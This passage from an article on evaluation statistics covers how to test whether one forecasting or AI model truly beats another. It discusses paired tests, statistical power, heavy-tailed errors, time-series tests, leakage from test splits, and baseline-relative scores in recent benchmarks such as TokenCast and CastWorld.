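An exact version treats each disagreement as a coin flip. *Visible Reasoning Is Not a Universal Optimizer* (2026), a study of AI-written analytics code, gives the formula, which yields p-values of 0.018 and 0.16 here. The exact version is safer when there are only a few disagreements. Readers can't run either version from the published accuracies of 48% and 51% alone, so a paper should report $b$ and $c$ or release the result for each item.

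The number of disagreements also determines how small a gap a test set can detect. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026), an audit of methods for answering questions about videos, gives the smallest gap that the test would detect 80% of the time, in percentage points:

$$100 \times 2.802\,\sqrt{\frac{(b+c)/n}{n}}.$$

The smallest gap between C and D that the test would detect 80% of the time is 3.4 points if the models are similar and 5.8 if they are dissimilar. Detecting a 3-point gap that often would take about 1,300 items for similar models and 3,750 for dissimilar ones. The audit had 200 questions, and two of its methods disagreed on 35 of them, so it could reliably detect only gaps of 8.3 points or more between those methods. A smaller observed gap can still be significant, as the 3-point gap is if C and D are similar, but the test would often miss a true gap of that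 size.

*With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) gives an example of two models that differ in accuracy by 2 points and agree on 90% of items. With 500 test items, the test would detect this difference only about 25% of the time, compared with nearly 80% for 2,000 items. If the models agreed on 97.5% of items, 500 would be enough.

McNemar's test assumes that the items are independent, but ten forecasts for the same product are not, because a model that is wrong about one is likely to be wrong about the others. *Visible Reasoning Is Not a Universal Optimizer* ran the same 304 queries under many conditions and calculated its margins of error by resampling whole queries, since resampling single results would have understated the uncertainty.

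Comparing more than two models also raises the chance of a false positive. Nine models make 36 pairs, so even if all nine were equally good, about two pairs would differ significantly at the 5% level by chance. Chandrahas (2026) used *evalci*, a software package for such tests, to reanalyse a ranking of nine language models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. After correction for the 36 comparisons, three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking were not significant. The simplest correction divides the 0.05 threshold by the number of comparisons. With only three comparisons, the threshold would be about 0.017, and the exact p-value of 0.018 for the similar models would not be significant.

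Instead of testing every pair of language models separately, *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) fits one statistical model to all the scores, with a term for each language model and a random term for each question or group of related questions. With two language models, this method gives the same answer as a paired test, and it also works for any larger number.

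### Uncertainty in an MRSE

Comparing two models on MRSE starts with the difference between their squared relative errors on each item. The usual 95% confidence interval is the average difference plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, which works when no single item has much influence on the average.

Suppose A and B forecast 100 items. A is 5% off on 99 of them and forecasts four times the true value on the other, while B is 40% too low on all 100. A's MRSE is 0.092 and B's is 0.160, a lead of 0.068 for A. The usual interval for that lead runs from −0.109 to 0.244, but A's MRSE can't be negative, so its lead can't exceed 0.160. The interval includes impossible values because it is symmetric, while almost all the uncertainty comes from one item, which can only reduce A's lead.

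A bootstrap does not assume symmetry. The evaluator draws 100 items at random from the test set, with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all, and then recalculates the lead. Each item's two forecasts must stay together in the draw. After repeating this thousands of times, the evaluator takes the range that contains the middle 95% of the leads. Here the interval is −0.112 to 0.158, which contains no impossible values, and A leads in 74% of the samples.

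However, a bootstrap only resamples items in the test set. If A gets 1% of all items this badly wrong, 37% of test sets of 100 items will contain none of these items. On those test sets, A's MRSE is 0.0025 and every bootstrap draw gives the same lead of 0.158, so the interval has zero width even though the lead is more than twice the true one.

A larger test set solves this problem if the variance of the squared relative errors is finite, but small true values can make the variance infinite. *Scalable semiparametric inference for the means of heavy-tailed distributions* (2016) cites Athreya's 1987 proof that the ordinary bootstrap then gives the wrong distribution for an average, however large the sample. *Bootstrapping the Mean Vector for the Observations in the Domain of Attraction* (2015) attributes this to the same few extreme values reappearing in the draws. According to *Bootstrap Diagnostic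 Tests* (2025), the bootstrap distribution stays random. Two evaluators with different, equally large test sets could therefore get quite different intervals.

One remedy is to draw far fewer items in each bootstrap resample than the test set contains. Another is to use a robust average, which limits the influence of extreme values and for which the ordinary bootstrap works. For example, an evaluator could cap each relative error at 1, test the difference between the two models' averages, and also report the MRSE with a list of the items that contribute most to it.

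### Forecasts made over time

Daily forecasts of the same series are rarely independent. A shock that makes today's forecast bad often affects tomorrow's too, and forecasts for a week ahead overlap for six days out of seven. Forecasters commonly use the Diebold-Mariano test for such data. As *Evaluating financial tail risk forecasts* (2025) explains, it starts from the difference $d_t$ between the two models' losses at each time $t$, for whatever loss the evaluator has chosen. The statistic is

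$$\text{DM} = \frac{\sqrt{T}\,\bar{d}}{\hat{s}},$$

where $T$ is the number of forecasts, $\bar{d}$ is the average difference, and $\hat{s}^2$ is an estimate of the variance that allows for correlation between nearby times. A value beyond ±1.96 is significant at the 5% level. For independent items with no order in time, there is no correlation to allow for, and the test is essentially a paired t-test.

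The Diebold-Mariano test also needs the differences to have a finite variance. Frederiksen, Matsui and Pedersen (2026), in *Heavy Tails and Predictive Ability Testing*, simulated differences with a true average of zero, so a 5% test should find a difference in 5% of simulations. They varied the tail index, which is lower when extreme values are more common. The variance is infinite when the index is below 2. In the simulations summarised here, most of the extreme values had the same sign.

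For MRSE and a fixed forecast, the tail index is half the shape $k$ of the gamma distribution discussed earlier, because the probability of a squared relative error above $x$ falls in proportion to $x^{-k/2}$. The extreme differences between the two models' errors tend to have the same sign, since the model with the higher forecasts has the larger errors on tiny outcomes. The percentages in the table show how often each test wrongly found a difference.

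| Tail index | Gamma shape k | Diebold-Mariano, 1,000 forecasts | Diebold-Mariano, 100,000 forecasts | Subsampling, 1,000 forecasts | Subsampling, 100,000 forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 2.2 | 71.2% | 70.6% | 50.4% | 15.1% |
| 1.3 | 2.6 | 35.2% | 33.0% | 15.3% | 6.0% |
| 1.5 | 3.0 | 18.0% | 16.3% | 8.3% | 4.9% |
| 1.9 | 3.8 | 8.0% | 6.0% | 4.6% | 4.0% |

More data hardly improves the Diebold-Mariano test. Subsampling, which Frederiksen and colleagues recommend, uses many shorter stretches of the same series to determine what counts as a surprising result. It does much better, but is unreliable even with 100,000 forecasts when the tails are heaviest. When positive and negative extremes were equally common, the Diebold-Mariano test was wrong only 3% to 8% of the time.

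The choice of test can change the conclusion. Frederiksen and colleagues compared ten ways of forecasting the risk of large daily moves in the exchange rate between the Korean won and the US dollar, over 6,333 days. On the Diebold-Mariano test, one sophisticated model appeared better than all nine others. With subsampling, that model was no longer significantly better than three simple methods that use only the most recent 125, 250 or 500 days.

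Rare large errors make comparisons unreliable even when the variance is finite. *Comparing tail forecasts* (2026) studies forecasts of a range that should almost always contain the outcome. A narrower range scores better until the outcome falls outside it. In a simulation of 250 forecasts with ranges meant to miss 1% of the time, the Diebold-Mariano test favoured the narrower range in 12% of samples. The paper proves that when so few misses are likely, any valid test has almost no power. The effective sample size is the number of misses, just as one item decided most of the comparison between A and B.

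A bootstrap for forecasts over time has to draw blocks of consecutive times so that correlated forecasts stay together. *CastWorld* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for AI agents that forecast time series, used this method for the language model DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The model's average MASE was 0.039 higher with 6 rounds of interaction than with 30, with a 95% interval from 0.009 to 0.071. It was 0.022 higher when the agent received no new information after its first forecast, but that interval ran from −0.004 to 0.052, so the true effect could be zero.

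### How the test split changes the ranking

A forecasting model should not be trained on data that would not exist at the time of its forecast. Hewamalage and colleagues list several ways this can happen, such as when a researcher rescales or smooths a whole series before setting aside the last part for testing. Hewamalage and colleagues generally prefer to test from several successive starting points, because a single test period might fall in a holiday season. Random splits can be legitimate for a model that uses only a fixed number of past values, if its errors are uncorrelated.

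Most studies of retweets and citations have split posts or papers at random. *From Leakage to Fidelity* tests seven models under three splits. The random split ignores dates. The time-ordered split divides the whole period into four equal windows. Models train by predicting growth in the second window from activity in the first, and are tested on predicting growth in the fourth from activity in the third. The new-user split uses the same windows, but no user appears in both the training and test data. The table gives the MSLE for physics papers from the APS journals, with each model's rank in brackets.

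| Model | Random split | Time-ordered split | New-user split |
|---|---|---|---|
| CasFlow | 1.058 (1) | 2.659 (5) | 1.838 (4) |
| CasTemp | 1.066 (2) | 1.924 (1) | 1.391 (1) |
| CasCN | 1.192 (3) | 2.496 (3) | 2.688 (6) |
| CTCP | 1.356 (4) | 2.802 (6) | 1.832 (3) |
| DeepHawkes | 1.431 (5) | 2.524 (4) | 2.343 (5) |
| VNOIP | 1.740 (6) | 2.399 (2) | 1.496 (2) |
| CasDo | 2.081 (7) | 4.839 (7) | 4.733 (7) |

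CasFlow ranks first on a random split but fifth when the test papers' growth comes later than anything in training. VNOIP rises from sixth to second. The change of winner from CasFlow to CasTemp matters less than it seems, because the two are less than 1% apart on the random split, but that small gap doesn't explain CasFlow's fall to fifth.

The paper attributes the low errors on the random split to leaked information. CasFlow's error is 151% higher with the time-ordered split, and VNOIP's is 38% higher. Some of this increase may come from a change in the task. With the random split, models predict a paper's growth after its first few years, while the time-ordered split includes every paper that is active in a window, however old. On Twitter, six of the seven models had a lower error with the time-ordered split than with the random one, the opposite of what leakage alone would produce.

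CasTemp ranked first on Twitter, Weibo and Taoke, an e-commerce data set, under all three splits, but the order of the other models changed. On Weibo, CasCN fell from third with the random split to last with the time-ordered one, but its error there was 2.587 ± 0.517, so its exact rank means little.

CasTemp is the paper's own model. The other six models ran with their published settings, while the paper examined different settings for CasTemp on Taoke. CasTemp's lead is largest on that dataset, with an MSLE of 0.80 against 2.29 for the next best model. CasDo scored 27.2, so its forecasts were typically off by a factor of at least 37. A constant forecast might well have beaten it, but the comparison doesn't include one.

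The paper also reports a tolerance accuracy for predicting purchases on Taoke, called Hit@40, which is the share of forecasts with a relative error below 40%. CasTemp scored 54.6% and the next best model 18.4%. Giving CasTemp the true popularity of each product, which no forecaster could have, improved its MSLE from 1.96 to 1.86 but lowered its Hit@40 to 53.7%. Both changes are within about one standard deviation, so it may be chance that one measure improved and the other worsened.

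### Recent designs with a built-in baseline

Some recent evaluations report relative MAE so that every score includes a comparison with a baseline. *TokenCast* (Ouyang, Yue and colleagues, 2026) uses it to evaluate forecasts of how many tokens, or word fragments, an AI agent will process during a task. Providers charge by the token, and the number of tokens can vary more than tenfold between runs of the same task. The paper uses 11,712 recorded runs of 240 tasks with six language models.

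The baseline is the median of the training tasks for the same benchmark, language model and stage of the task. Ouyang and colleagues keep all runs of a task on the same side of the split, because a model could otherwise do well by matching test runs to training runs of the same task. They give every task equal weight, however many runs it has. The score is the mean absolute error (MAE), and the median is the constant forecast that minimises it.

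The table gives results for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems. The first and last rows show predictions of the tokens for the whole task or the rest of it, and the middle rows show predictions for a single call to the language model. The ratios in brackets are relative to the historical median.

| When the forecast is made | Historical median | Best of four rivals | TokenCast |
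|---|---|---|---|
| Before the task | 179,000 | 152,000 (0.85) | 144,000 (0.80) |
| Before a call | 74.2 | 69.5 (0.94) | 64.5 (0.87) |
| During a call | 80.3 | 74.6 (0.93) | 38.9 (0.48) |
| After a call | 130,000 | 115,000 (0.88) | 80,000 (0.62) |

Averaged over the four stages, the competing methods score between 0.92 and 0.94, so they barely improve on a forecast that ignores the task. One of them uses the language model's estimate of its own token use. Its error during a call was 80.2 tokens, almost the same as the error from predicting the median. Without the first column, a reader would see that TokenCast had halved the error of some established methods, but not how weak those methods were.

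Over all 96 combinations of benchmark, language model and stage, TokenCast's error was on average 14.5% lower than that of the best rival in each. The whole lead came from forecasts made during a task. Before the task, TokenCast's error was 2.2% higher on average, and it was higher in 15 of 24 combinations. Before a call, it was higher in another nine. For a language model missing from its training data, TokenCast's error before a call was 1.02 times a median forecast's, so it did no better than the median forecast. Data from 20 tasks with the new model brought the ratio down to 0.95.

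In *How Much is Left?*, Merzouk, Carpov and colleagues (2026) use a stricter baseline. They train linear probes to estimate, from a language model's internal activations, how many tokens its answer will contain. Their baseline always predicts the median length of the test answers, which no forecaster could know in advance but which gives the lowest possible MAE for a constant prediction on those answers. On ordinary text, the probes' errors at the end of the prompt were 0.57 to 0.88 times the baseline's.

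They also estimated the smallest possible error, which evaluators can rarely do. They used the language model Llama-3.1-8B to generate ten new answers to each question in a set of school mathematics problems, and measured how much the answers' lengths varied.

| Forecast of the answer's length | MAE in tokens |
|---|---|
| Median of the test answers | 58.7 |
| Regression on the prompt's length and wording | 50.5 |
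| Probe | 42.3 |
| Spread between answers to the same question | 34.8 |

No forecast that uses only the prompt can do much better than 34.8, so the probe achieves 69% of the possible improvement on the median. The regression shows that about half of the probe's advantage is available from the prompt's text, without the activations. Merzouk and colleagues left out answers that hit the length limit, because their true length is unknown. These are probably among the longest, so the results don't apply to the answers where an underestimate would matter most.

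A probe trained on one data set and tested on another also has to be more accurate than always guessing the median of the new data. Probes trained on ordinary text did so in 29 of 44 cases, while those trained on artificial counting exercises did so in 2 of 28.

CastWorld uses its baseline differently. Pan and colleagues gave 15 language models the same 250 forecasting tasks, along with data on weather, events and similar past cases. They fixed each task's scoring rules before the evaluation. The forecast score $F$ is 100 for a perfect forecast and, in its basic form, 50 when the MASE and its squared-error counterpart both equal 1. An invalid final forecast gets a total score of zero.

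The reference is a forecast that uses only the past values of the series, scored by the same rules. If its score is $F^0$, the agent gets an adequacy factor

$$a = 2 - \frac{F^0}{F},$$

limited to the range from 0 to 1. An agent that matches the reference gets $a = 1$, and one that scores half as much gets 0. The factor then enters the efficiency score, $E = 70a + (0.6 - 0.3a)C$, where $C$ measures how economically the agent used time and tokens. This prevents an agent from earning a high efficiency score with a quick but poor forecast.

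The reference has little effect on the total, however, because efficiency counts for only 5% of it. An agent whose $F$ falls from the reference's level to half of it loses between 2 and 3.5 points out of 100 through this factor, although it loses many more points directly from the lower $F$. An agent also gains nothing from the factor by beating the reference, so the total score alone doesn't show whether the extra information made the forecast better than one based on past values. Reporting the ratio $F/F^0$ would show that.
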